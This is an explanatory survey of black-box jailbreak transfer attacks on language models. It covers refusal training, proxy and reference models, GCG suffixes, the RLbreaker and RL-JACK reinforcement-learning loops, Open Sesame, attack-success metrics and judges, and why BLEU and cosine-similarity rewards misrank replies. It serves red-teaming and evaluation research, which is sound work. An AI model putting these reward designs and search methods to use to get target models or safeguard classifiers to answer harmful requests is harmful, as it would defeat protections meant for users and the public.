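# How black-box jailbreak attacks transfer between language models that refuse differently

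## Target, proxy and refusal: the parts of a transfer attack

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt describe an attacker who starts with a prompt P that the model refuses and submits an altered prompt P′ to get an on-topic reply to P.

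Many jailbreak attacks involve two models. The target model is the one under attack. The attacker can send it messages and read its replies but cannot inspect its internals. The proxy model is a second model that the attacker can use freely, often one whose developer has published its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). An attack transfers when someone develops it on one model and it then succeeds on another. How often this happens depends partly on how each model came to refuse requests.

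### How a chat model learns to refuse

In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. Much of that text comes from the internet, and the model can pick up toxic behaviour from it, as Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025). The pre-training objective does not reward declining a request, and models learn to refuse in later stages.

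The simplest of these is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests together with the replies they want, and adjust the weights so that those replies become more probable. For safety they add harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as a weighted sum:

loss = α × (loss on refusals to harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers to benign requests)

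The loss is low when the model gives the wanted reply a high probability, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. A model can learn to refuse from a small amount of refusal data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the training examples and the model then replied safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

The examples show the model which reply to give but not what in the request called for it. Xue and colleagues removed the harmful part from harmful training requests and gave the model what was left. For example, a request about burgling a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.63% of these cleaned-up requests before safety fine-tuning. It refused 71.37% after fine-tuning with α at 0.2, and all of them with α at 1, meaning harmful examples only. So a model can refuse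 a request because of harmless wording that appeared alongside something harmful in its training data. Two models fine-tuned on different data will probably learn to refuse in response to different wording.

Preference optimisation trains a model using judgements about which of two or more replies to the same prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model to predict these judgements, then trains the chat model to produce replies that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which drops the reward model and trains the chat model directly on pairs of replies. When the aim is safety, the preferred reply to a harmful request is a refusal and the rejected one is an answer. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) samples three answers to each harmful prompt from the model itself, then adds one refusal, obtained by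 using a system instruction to make the same model refuse.

Developers usually run supervised fine-tuning first and preference training second. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat models, describes supervised safety fine-tuning followed by RLHF with a reward model for safety alone. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reran the research institute Ai2's public recipe for training a small model, which uses 866,138 fine-tuning examples and then 378,301 preference pairs. Preference training can also make a model refuse too much. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) warns that a model may start refusing everything if every preferred reply is a refusal. Of the models it tested, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was the safest but also refused harmless requests most often.

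Refusal is also less binary than it used to be. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) shows o3 fully answering a technical question about igniting fireworks but refusing a blunter request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to h × s, where h measures how helpful a reply is and s how safe, each from 0 to 1. An unsafe reply scores zero however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives can score well. The model may therefore answer, give general guidance without working details, or decline with reasons and suggestions. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research in the same direction.

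### The four parts of refusal behaviour

Two models can both count as "safe" and still refuse differently. They can differ in which requests they decline, how firmly they decline, what words they use, and whether the model itself or another component issues the refusal.

The requests a model refuses depend on its developer's policy and on accidents of the training data. OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing used to be based on whether the user was seeking instructions, but is now based on whether the reply would make harm materially easier. A user who asks how car thieves work can therefore now get a broad overview.

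Repeating a request shows how firmly a model refuses it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests a hundred times, with the wording unchanged and a common setting that lets replies vary. Every request got at least one reply without stock refusal phrases, though some replies were incoherent or off topic. For half of the requests, a language model acting as judge scored at least one reply as a success. In the main benchmark, the same plain requests had never succeeded against Llama 2.

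Some researchers count an attack as successful if the response contains no refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". A model that declines by offering safer advice may never use such phrases, so its refusals may be counted as successful attacks.

Many services put a safeguard model beside the chat model, a separate classifier that checks prompts or answers and can block them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it evades such a monitor and draws a harmful reply. An attacker who practises on an open model without a safeguard never tests the attack against a monitor. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a service has one, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) gives this as a reason to draw few conclusions from closed models.

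### Why an attacker wants a second model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) sorts access to a model into levels. With black-box access, a person can design inputs, submit them and study the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the internal activations and the gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would change the output. Grey-box access is between the two. An ordinary chat user has black-box access. Peláez-González and colleagues explain that the vendor hides the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation, and does not let the user write the opening of the model's reply. Some APIs have exposed more. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues report that in February 2024 OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step.

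Someone who sees only a model's text learns very little from a refusal. Suppose a developer has trained a cooking assistant to decline all questions about sourdough, and a user tries two rewordings. Both get "I can't help with that," although the chance of getting a recipe was one in a million with the first and one in a hundred with the second. Asking again is a slow way to detect the difference. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that at p = 0.01, 90 attempts bring this chance to only about 60%. Even then, the user knows that the second wording is better but not which word to change next.

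A proxy can fill that gap in two roles. A reference model writes the answer the attacker wants. It has no ban on sourdough, so it produces a recipe, and the attacker scores each of the target's replies by its closeness to that recipe, for instance with BLEU (shared word sequences) or cosine similarity (closeness of meaning). A reply that mentions flour and proving times now ranks above a flat "no", so the attacker can tell which prompts are getting closer to a recipe. A source model is one the attacker practises on. It refuses sourdough questions too, but the attacker can read its probabilities and gradients, adjust a prompt until it produces a recipe, and then send that prompt to the target.

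*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes direct attacks from transfer attacks by their source model. A jailbreaking method uses a source system L₀ to build altered prompts, then tries them on the target L. The attack is direct if L₀ and L are the same, and a transfer attack if they differ. Some attacks combine the two approaches. Hayase and colleagues, for example, used a local model to shortlist candidate prompts, then used the target's outputs to choose among them.

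The two roles fail for different reasons. A reference model fails when its answers are a poor goal. If it refuses or gets the recipe wrong, the steering can work as intended and still not produce a usable recipe. A source model fails when its weaknesses differ from the target's. The wording that worked may have exploited a gap in the proxy's fine-tuning data that the target's data doesn't have. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) ties transfer to how similar the two models' internal representations are, which has no obvious bearing on whether a recipe is any good. The two roles therefore need different qualities in a proxy. A model that refuses nothing can be an excellent reference model, but it is nearly useless as a source model, because every wording works on it and the attacker learns nothing about getting past a refusal.

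### Counting successes

Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which it gets an answer that a judge counts as a success. When the attacker can try several times, a request normally counts as a success if any one reply passes. This makes a high ASR easier to reach with twenty attempts per request than with one.

Some models answer some harmful requests without any attack. For that reason Meade and colleagues report the ASR gain: the success rate with the attack minus the rate for the same requests sent plainly, with negative values set to zero. The correction can reverse an impression. With a language model as judge, Nguyen and colleagues measured an ASR of 34% on the open model Vicuna and 18% on Llama 2 for GCG, an attack that appends a computer-searched string to the request. Vicuna looks like the easier victim. But it had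 already answered 24% of the plain requests and Llama 2 none, so the gain was 10 points on Vicuna and 18 on Llama 2. (With 50 requests per model, that is five requests against nine.)

The judge can be a person. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, the last including replies that miss the point of the question. Automatic judges come in three main kinds:

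- A keyword list counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The list in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) contains "I apologize" and "I cannot", but also "illegal" and "Hello!", so a compliant answer that opens with a greeting counts as a refusal.
- A classifier is a smaller model trained on labelled replies, which gives each new reply a risk score.
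- A language-model judge follows written instructions. Under the published StrongREJECT rules a refusal scores 0, and any other reply scores (s + c − 2) / 8, where s and c rate how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5, so ratings of 4 and 3 pass (0.625) and two 3s do not.

Their averages over three open models show how much hangs on the choice:

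| Attack | Keyword list | Classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages such as Zulu | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Plain request, no attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Replies that only translated the request back into English explain the translation figure. The researchers found 31 of these among the 50 replies selected for Vicuna. Such replies contain neither a refusal phrase nor an answer. The judges also can't be ranked from lenient to strict, because the classifier passed far more translation attacks than the language model did but no cases of nested fiction. Without independent labels for each reply, nobody can tell which judge was wrong when they disagreed. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret when reported without the judge or the number of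 attempts.

### From image classifiers to GCG

Transfer attacks are older than chat models. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and that the same altered images often fooled other networks, even ones trained on different data. Images of digits altered to fool one small network caused an error rate of 20.3% on another, while stronger random noise caused no errors. Attackers could exploit this without access to the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) trained a substitute on labels obtained by querying the target, an early use of a proxy as the source model, and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to other kinds of classifier. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable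 Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that images made to cause any error transferred easily. Those made against one large network left four others with 11% to 19% accuracy on pictures they had all classified correctly in their original form. Images made to produce a particular wrong label almost never produced that label on other networks, unless the attacker developed them on several networks at once. Hayase and colleagues see the same split in language models, where a transferred prompt can get a model to comply with a request but cannot make it return a text fixed in advance.

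The best-known transfer attack on chat models is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It leaves the request unchanged and appends a suffix, a string of tokens found by a search that uses the source model's gradients to make that model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The researchers optimized suffixes on 25 requests at once against two sizes of Vicuna, adding two Guanaco models in one run, and tested them on 388 other requests. The best single suffix succeeded on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 34.5% to GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% for the requests without a suffix. The paper's better-known, higher figures count a request as a success if any of several suffixes works. By that measure, the attack succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to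 GPT-4, 66.0% to Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% to Anthropic's Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's replies, which made the source model in some sense a copy of the target. They also noticed what looked like a content filter on Claude's chat interface, but not on its API. These results are for 2023 models, whose developers were told about the attack before publication, and later tests on other models found much less consistent transfer.

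## How an attack steers the target toward a proxy's answer

Unlike GCG, an attack with a reference model runs its search on the target itself. A well-documented example is RLbreaker, which Chen, Nie and colleagues introduced in *When LLM Meets DRL* (2024). (DRL is deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward.)

### The loop in RLbreaker

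RLbreaker treats a prompt as two parts: the harmful question q, which stays the same, and a structure m, the framing text around it. A function E puts the question into the structure, and the target f returns a reply u. For each question the attacker looks for the best structure:

m* = the structure m that maximises K(q, u), where u = f(E(m, q))

K stands for a score of how well the reply answers the question. The attacker has no such score ready-made, so RLbreaker builds one from a proxy's answers. Training runs as follows:

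1. A version of the small open model Vicuna-7b without safety training answers each training question once. These are the reference answers.
2. The attack combines a question with a starting structure. A small neural network, the policy, picks one of five kinds of rewrite, such as shortening or rephrasing.
3. A helper model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) carries out the rewrite, and the target answers the new prompt.
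4. An encoder turns the target's reply and the reference answer into embeddings, and their cosine similarity becomes the reward.
5. The round ends if the reward exceeds 0.7 or after five steps. Otherwise the policy picks another rewrite for the latest prompt.

With û for the reference answer and Φ for the encoder, the reward is:

r = Φ(u) · Φ(û) / (‖Φ(u)‖ × ‖Φ(û)‖)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the embeddings' lengths means that only their directions affect the result.

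For the cooking assistant that declines all questions about sourdough, the reference answer might be a full recipe. In this example, with invented scores, the first rewrite gets a flat refusal, which scores 0.55. The second gets a paragraph on why bread needs time to rise, which scores 0.66. The third gets quantities and proving times, which score 0.78 and end the round. A test for whether the reply contains a recipe would have given the first two replies the same score, so the policy could not have learned from the difference between them.

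The policy is trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes well-rewarded choices more probable but limits how much the probabilities can change in one update.

Each choice also gets credit for later rewards, with less credit the later they come. A rewrite that scores poorly can therefore become more likely if it leads to a successful one.

The policy takes an embedding of the latest prompt as input. Chen and colleagues left out the target's reply to save computation, so the reply affects the policy only through the reward, and the policy cannot respond to the reason a target gave for declining. In *TrailBlazer*, Yoon, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing attacks make too little use of weaknesses revealed in earlier turns, and they propose a policy that uses the interaction history.

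RLbreaker needs the reference model's answers only for its training questions, which were 40% of the 520 in Chen and colleagues' experiment. When the trained policy attacks a new question, the attacker uses GPT-4 to judge from each reply whether the attack has succeeded. The researchers also compared test replies with reference answers, but only to report average similarity as an extra measure.

As judged by GPT-4, RLbreaker succeeded on every test question against Vicuna-7b and the larger open model Mixtral. It succeeded on 74.1% of questions against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 52.5% against the 70-billion-parameter version and 36.9% against GPT-3.5. The best of the five rival attacks reached 15.0% on the larger Llama 2 and 30.0% on GPT-3.5.

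These rates allow for many attempts. If one starting structure fails, the attack tries another, up to 200 for Vicuna and 1,000 for the large Llama 2, with an overall cap of 10,000 queries to the target. GPT-4 is used both to stop the search and to score the result, so if it occasionally accepts a bad reply, more attempts make such an error more likely. Chen and colleagues tested whether this stopping rule explained their lead by applying it to the rival attacks on the small Llama 2. GCG gained most, rising from 50.3% to 57.8%, but remained well below RLbreaker's 74.1%, so the rule may raise all the figures but does not explain the gap.

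### Why compare answers at all?

Chen and colleagues reject two simpler rewards, a keyword list and a harm detector, because neither checks whether a reply addresses the question. In one of their examples, the target was asked about breaking into a government database but described how to exploit a sensor system instead. The reply contains harmful material and no refusal, but it doesn't help the person who asked.

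Their measurements show that these tests can disagree widely. GPTFUZZER, a rival attack that picks rewrites at random, uses a harm detector to choose which prompts to keep. Against Mixtral, its replies passed that detector on every question, but GPT-4 accepted only 56.9%. Keyword lists can also reject replies that GPT-4 accepts, because some of RLbreaker's prompts lead the target to write a dialogue in which one character refuses and another answers. On Vicuna-7b, the keyword list passed 32.5% of RLbreaker's replies, while GPT-4 accepted all of them. GPT-4 is an imperfect check on relevance, though, since it is mainly instructed to judge whether a reply promotes harm or gives dangerous instructions.

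A reference answer gives the attacker a specific text to aim for, so both a refusal and an off-topic reply should score lower than a real answer. But a reply that answers the question well can also score low if it does so differently from the reference model, a problem that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

The other argument for comparing answers is that the policy can learn more from each attempt. A keyword reward is 0 or 1, and against a target that refuses most requests, it is nearly always 0 at the start of training. Similarity gives every reply a graded score. When Chen and colleagues replaced RLbreaker's similarity reward with a keyword reward, GPT-4 accepted fewer replies from both GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model.

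The same group reports exact figures for a related attack in *RL-JACK* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2024). RL-JACK uses the same similarity reward with a threshold of 0.75, and its policy chooses among ten kinds of rewrite instead of five. Replacing the similarity reward with a keyword reward cut its success rate from 89.7% to 69.7% on Vicuna-7b and from 62.5% to 40.3% on the large Llama 2.

That comparison measured success with a keyword check, and the agent trained to pass the check passed it less often than the agent trained on similarity. The check ignores relevance, so better relevance cannot explain the result. The graded similarity reward probably helped by giving the policy more to learn from. The drop in GPT-4's verdicts on RLbreaker is better evidence that comparing answers also improves their content, though it cannot separate this effect from the benefit of a graded reward.

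RL-JACK also gives the better evidence that a learned policy matters. When it chose rewrites at random, it succeeded on 2.0% of questions for Vicuna-7b and none for the large Llama 2. Both papers also offer a mathematical argument about finding one marked cell in an n × n grid. Visiting the cells in order takes at most n² visits, while random guessing needs about 3n² for a 95% chance of success. The calculation shows how many visits are wasted by returning to the same cells, but it is little evidence for the value of feedback because neither searcher learns anything from the cells it visits.

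A language model could also score the replies directly, with no reference answer. Chen and colleagues decided against this for training because it would take too much computation. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, which rates from 0 to 10 how well a reply matches the objective (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The reward depends on a × (c + d), so a reply with a = 0 gets no reward, however harmful or detailed it is. This design needs no reference model, but it makes the attack dependent on the judge's ratings.

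### Steering toward a stock phrase

Before RLbreaker, *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) also used cosine similarity, but with a different target text. It used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each generation, recombines them and makes small random changes. Each candidate was a suffix of 20 to 60 tokens. The algorithm added it to a sample of 50 requests and scored it by the average cosine similarity between the target model's replies and the target text.

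That text was a stock opening in which the model agrees to help, so the attack needed no reference model. Lapid and colleagues argue that a request rarely has a single good answer, so a specific answer is a poor goal. In the RL-JACK paper, Chen and colleagues reply that a model can produce the agreeable opening and then continue with something unrelated. Both objections have force, because a reference answer that specifies the content also penalises other good answers, and a stock opening that suits any request leaves the content unspecified.

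Open Sesame's success measure has the same weakness as its goal. A reply counts as a success if it begins with the stock opening and contains none of a few refusal phrases. On this measure the attack averaged 94% to 96% on Vicuna-7b and about 98% to 99% on the small Llama 2, depending on the encoder. Requests without a suffix scored 0.6% on Vicuna and 16.3% on Llama 2. Nguyen and colleagues, who used a language-model judge, found the opposite order, with Llama 2 more resistant than Vicuna. The two studies used different test sets, but the reversal suggests that Open Sesame's measure reflects how a reply begins more than whether it helps.

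The search also took 50,000 to 150,000 queries, depending on the number of candidates, but it produced one suffix meant to work on many requests. RLbreaker instead adapts its prompt to each question.

Cosine similarity is the documented choice for comparing a reply with a reference answer. BLEU would be simpler because it needs no encoder, but no published attack is known to use BLEU similarity to a proxy's answer as its objective. *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (2024) uses BLEU in a defence, to tell whether a model has repeated a text or refused to.

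The closest published criticism concerns another word-based score, Jaccard similarity, which measures the share of distinct words that two texts have in common. In *ForgeDAN*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) fault the earlier attack AutoDAN for relying on it. They call such measures shallow and use embeddings instead. Their objection would also apply to BLEU, since a paraphrase can keep the meaning of a recipe while sharing few of its words.

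### A graded reward or a yes-or-no reward?

The RL-JACK ablation changed both what the reward measured and whether it was graded. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity in both conditions. One agent received a continuous reward based on the similarity score, and the other received 1 for a similarity above 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

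They rebuilt RLbreaker's loop and attacked four open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 20 harmful requests and reference answers from an unaligned Vicuna. They repeated the training with five random seeds. A reply counted as a success if its similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.7 and it contained no refusal keyword. The table gives success rates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

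| Target | Plain requests | Yes-or-no reward | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.75% (1.8–25.6) | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% (16.3–33.7) | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% (3.1–29.4) | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8% (28.2–49.3) | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) |

The continuous reward did better on both Llama models, but only by about four points, and the intervals overlap. The yes-or-no reward did better by 17 points on Qwen3-4B and 10 points on Tiny-aya. The evidence for this second finding is stronger because the intervals do not overlap. The paper's abstract names graded rewards among the main drivers of success, which fits only the Llama results.

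Against Llama-3.2-3B, the better attack gained only about 10 points over sending the requests unchanged, while the better attack against Qwen3-4B gained about 47. Comparing only the final success rates would understate how differently the two models responded to the attack.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that refusal rates explain the split. If a target refuses almost everything, a yes-or-no reward stays at zero and the agent learns little, but a continuous reward still separates bad attempts from worse ones. If a target often complies, the agent sees enough successes to learn from, and a continuous reward may hinder it by rewarding replies that come close without succeeding.

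The plain-request results fit this hypothesis poorly. Qwen3-4B resisted plain requests about as well as the smaller Llama model and better than the larger one, yet the yes-or-no reward worked best on it. The hypothesis could still hold if it concerns how readily a model complies with rewritten requests instead. An experiment on the length of each round gives this version some support. Rounds of five steps worked best with Qwen3-4B, while the Llama models complied more often in longer rounds. The researchers did not measure how often early rewrites succeeded on each model, which would test the idea more directly.

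Another possible explanation is how the study measured success. According to the paper's appendix, the yes-or-no reward also required the absence of refusal keywords, so one agent was trained on almost the same measure later used to evaluate it. The appendix also defines the continuous reward as the highest similarity among the requests attacked together, divided by the number of steps, while the main text defines it as the average similarity. If the researchers used the appendix version, one good reply could earn a high reward even when the other requests failed, and the reward would give the agent little incentive to raise the overall success rate.

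Mohammedalamen and colleagues therefore used the same similarity score in training both agents and in judging whether they had succeeded. Without an independent judge, we can't tell whether the replies became more useful or only more like Vicuna's. The researchers left out language-model judges because earlier work had found them unreliable on adversarial replies. They also note that some reference answers may be refusals, which could inflate the success rates.

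In further runs, the researchers used a safeguard model to check each prompt before it reached the target, and then to check the target's reply. The safeguard replaced anything it flagged with a fixed refusal. They tried two versions each of Llama-Guard and ShieldGemma. The continuous reward did better than the yes-or-no reward in every combination of target and safeguard, including those with Qwen3-4B and Tiny-aya, where the yes-or-no reward had done better without a safeguard.

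This reversal supports the idea that a continuous reward helps when successes are rare. But the agent can't learn from it which blocked prompts came closest to passing the safeguard, because they all get the same refusal text and therefore the same similarity score for a given request. Once a prompt gets through, the continuous reward can distinguish a partial answer from a block, while the yes-or-no reward stays at zero until the reply reaches the threshold. The runs also lasted only 10,000 training steps, which left the yes-or-no agent little time to find its first successes.

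Attacks generally succeeded less often with ShieldGemma than with Llama-Guard. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma did not consistently block more than the 2-billion-parameter version, and the larger Llama-Guard did better than the smaller one with some targets and worse with others.

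## How BLEU and cosine similarity score an answer, and what they miss

An attack that uses a reference answer to choose prompts depends on how well its score ranks the target's replies. If a refusal scores higher than a real answer, the attacker keeps the prompt that produced the refusal and drops the one that worked. Both BLEU and cosine similarity can cause this error, because BLEU gives low scores to answers worded differently from the reference, and cosine similarity can give a high score to a refusal that mentions the same topic.

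### BLEU: counting shared word sequences

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced BLEU as an automatic way to evaluate machine translation. It compares a candidate text with a reference by counting n-grams, which are sequences of n words. The usual version, BLEU-4, uses sequences of one to four words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Each pₙ is a precision, the share of the candidate's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. BLEU clips the counts, so a sequence counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, the text "flour flour flour flour" would have a p₁ of 1 against any recipe that contains the word "flour". If the recipe contains it once, clipping reduces p₁ to 1/4.

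The geometric mean of the four precisions is the fourth root of their product. It is zero if any precision is zero, unlike an ordinary average.

BP is the brevity penalty. Precision doesn't measure what a candidate leaves out, so without the penalty a short fragment copied from the reference would score 1. The penalty equals 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c is the number in the candidate.

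Suppose the reference answer is "mix the flour and water then bake for one hour", which has ten words. The table scores four replies against it:

| Reply | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| combine water with flour and cook sixty minutes in the oven | 4/11 | 1/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 1 | 0 |
| I cannot explain how to mix the flour and water then bake | 7/12 | 6/11 | 5/10 | 4/9 | 1 | 0.52 |
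| mix the flour and water | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| I cannot help with that | 0/5 | 0/4 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 0.37 | 0 |

The first reply is a correct paraphrase. It shares four single words with the reference ("water", "flour", "and", "the") and one pair ("flour and"), but no sequence of three or four words, so its BLEU score is 0. The flat refusal in the last row also scores 0. The second reply is a refusal too, but it repeats seven consecutive words of the reference. The product of its precisions is about 0.071, and the fourth root of that is about 0.52, the highest score in the table. An attacker who chose prompts by BLEU would keep the one that produced this refusal.

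*PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* found in its experiments that a model's refusal to repeat a text had a BLEU score of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 against that text.

Many implementations use smoothing to avoid the zeros. One common form adds 1 to the numerator and denominator of every fraction except p₁. The paraphrase then scores 0.16, which separates it from the flat refusal at 0. But the refusal that repeats the recipe rises to 0.55, so smoothing does not fix the worst error.

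Part of the problem is that an attack usually scores one reply against one reference answer, while translators can score a whole test set and compare each candidate with several references. The original method adds up the matches over the test set before it divides, so one sentence without a four-word match lowers the score only slightly. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) describes precision as a comparison with a set of documents by human authors, and a phrase that is missing from one may appear in another.

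The source text also fixes what a translation should mean, whereas a request for a bread recipe has many good answers with different ingredients and steps. Even for translation, *BLEU Deconstructed* found that a simplified version of BLEU agreed better with human judgements than the standard formula.

### Cosine similarity: comparing directions

RLbreaker's reward uses cosine similarity, which avoids BLEU's dependence on exact words by comparing the directions of two embeddings, a and b. The score is a · b, the sum of the products of numbers in the same positions, divided by the product of the embeddings' lengths. An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, none with a meaning a reader could name. To show the arithmetic, suppose an embedding has only three numbers, which measure how much the text concerns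 bread (topic), how much instruction it gives (method) and how much it declines (refusal). The values below are invented.

| Text | (topic, method, refusal) | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference recipe | (3, 2, 0) | 1 |
| Correct but different recipe | (1, 3, 0) | 0.79 |
| Refusal that talks about bread | (3, 0, 1) | 0.79 |
| Partial recipe with a warning | (3, 1, 1) | 0.92 |
| Instructions for changing a tyre | (0, 3, 0) | 0.55 |
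| Flat refusal | (0, 0, 3) | 0 |

For the different recipe, a · b is 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 9, and the lengths are √13 and √10. For the refusal that mentions bread, a · b is 3 × 3 + 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 9, and the lengths are again √13 and √10. Both score 9 / (√13 × √10), or about 0.79, so both would pass the 0.7 threshold that ends a round in RLbreaker. No other threshold could separate them, because their scores are equal.

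The score can still be useful in a search, even though it rates the refusal too highly. In the example, it rises from 0.79 for the refusal to 0.92 when the attacker finds a prompt that elicits some method, as in the fourth row. But a search that stops at 0.7 would end at the refusal, and one that continues will favour the partial recipe over the complete but different one.

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) studies ways to reword a text so that a classifier mislabels it, which required checking that the new text kept its meaning. The paper compares a sentence calling a project a complete success that exceeded all expectations with one calling it a complete failure that fell short of them. The Universal Sentence Encoder, an older encoder, gave the pair a cosine similarity of 0.82. BERTScore, which matches the embeddings of individual words, gave 0.96. GPT-4o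 rated their similarity 1 on a scale from 1 to 10. BLEU-4 for this pair, ignoring punctuation, is about 0.40.

The same encoder gave only 0.29 to a marketing text message and a rewrite that added some details but still asked the reader to call the same number. Sultana and colleagues thought the rewrite served the sender's purpose just as well, yet this pair scored far lower than the pair with opposite meanings.

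They attribute such errors to weaknesses found in BERT, a model behind many encoders, which handles negation, opposites, names and numbers poorly. A wrong oven temperature in a recipe, for example, might barely change the score. These findings date from 2019 to 2021, and newer encoders may do better. Two pairs of texts are also too few to show how common the errors are.

Language models also make errors when they rate similarity. Sultana and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B gave high ratings to many rewrites that were much shorter than the original and kept only fragments of it.

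### Does similarity track judged success?

Chen and colleagues evaluated RLbreaker and competing attacks by the average cosine similarity of the replies to the reference answers and by the share of replies that GPT-4 accepted as answering the question. In the table, PAIR is an attack in which a second language model revises the request after seeing the target's replies, and Cipher sends requests in encoded form. Each cell gives the average similarity, then the share accepted.

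| Attack | Llama 2 (70B) | Mixtral | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLbreaker | 0.796 / 52.5% | 0.748 / 100% | 0.734 / 36.9% |
| AutoDAN | 0.681 / 14.7% | 0.774 / 67.5% | – |
| GPTFUZZER | 0.697 / 15.0% | 0.786 / 56.9% | 0.686 / 10.3% |
| PAIR | 0.701 / 0.9% | 0.684 / 15.0% | 0.682 / 9.1% |
| Cipher | 0.697 / 10.9% | 0.656 / 18.4% | 0.704 / 30.0% |
| GCG | 0.603 / 6.6% | 0.622 / 11.9% | – |

Similarity is a poor guide to how often an attack works, although it is related to success rate. On GPT-3.5, the four attacks rank in the same order by either measure, and on the other two targets GCG has the lowest similarity and a low success rate.

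Cosine similarity and GPT-4's verdicts disagree most clearly for PAIR on Llama 2, which ranks second of six attacks by similarity but last by GPT-4's verdicts. GPT-4 rejected over 99% of the replies, so the average similarity of 0.701 comes almost entirely from failed attacks. Even if the few accepted replies had all scored 1, the rejected ones would still average 0.698, almost exactly RLbreaker's threshold.

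On Mixtral, the error is in the opposite direction. GPT-4 accepted all of RLbreaker's replies, which had an average similarity of 0.748, but rejected 43% of GPTFUZZER's, which averaged 0.786. Chen and colleagues attribute this to good answers that differ from the reference answer. RLbreaker's stopping rule probably also contributes, because it relies on GPT-4's judgment and ignores similarity.

Their explanation can't account for PAIR, whose replies had high similarity but didn't answer the question. Replies would score this way if they discussed the subject without giving the requested instructions, as the refusal in the bread example does.

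The same mismatch appears when Chen and colleagues reused prompts made for Mixtral on the small Llama 2. Replies to GPTFUZZER's prompts had a higher average cosine similarity than replies to RLbreaker's (0.764 against 0.645), but GPT-4 accepted fewer of them (15.0% against 26.9%).

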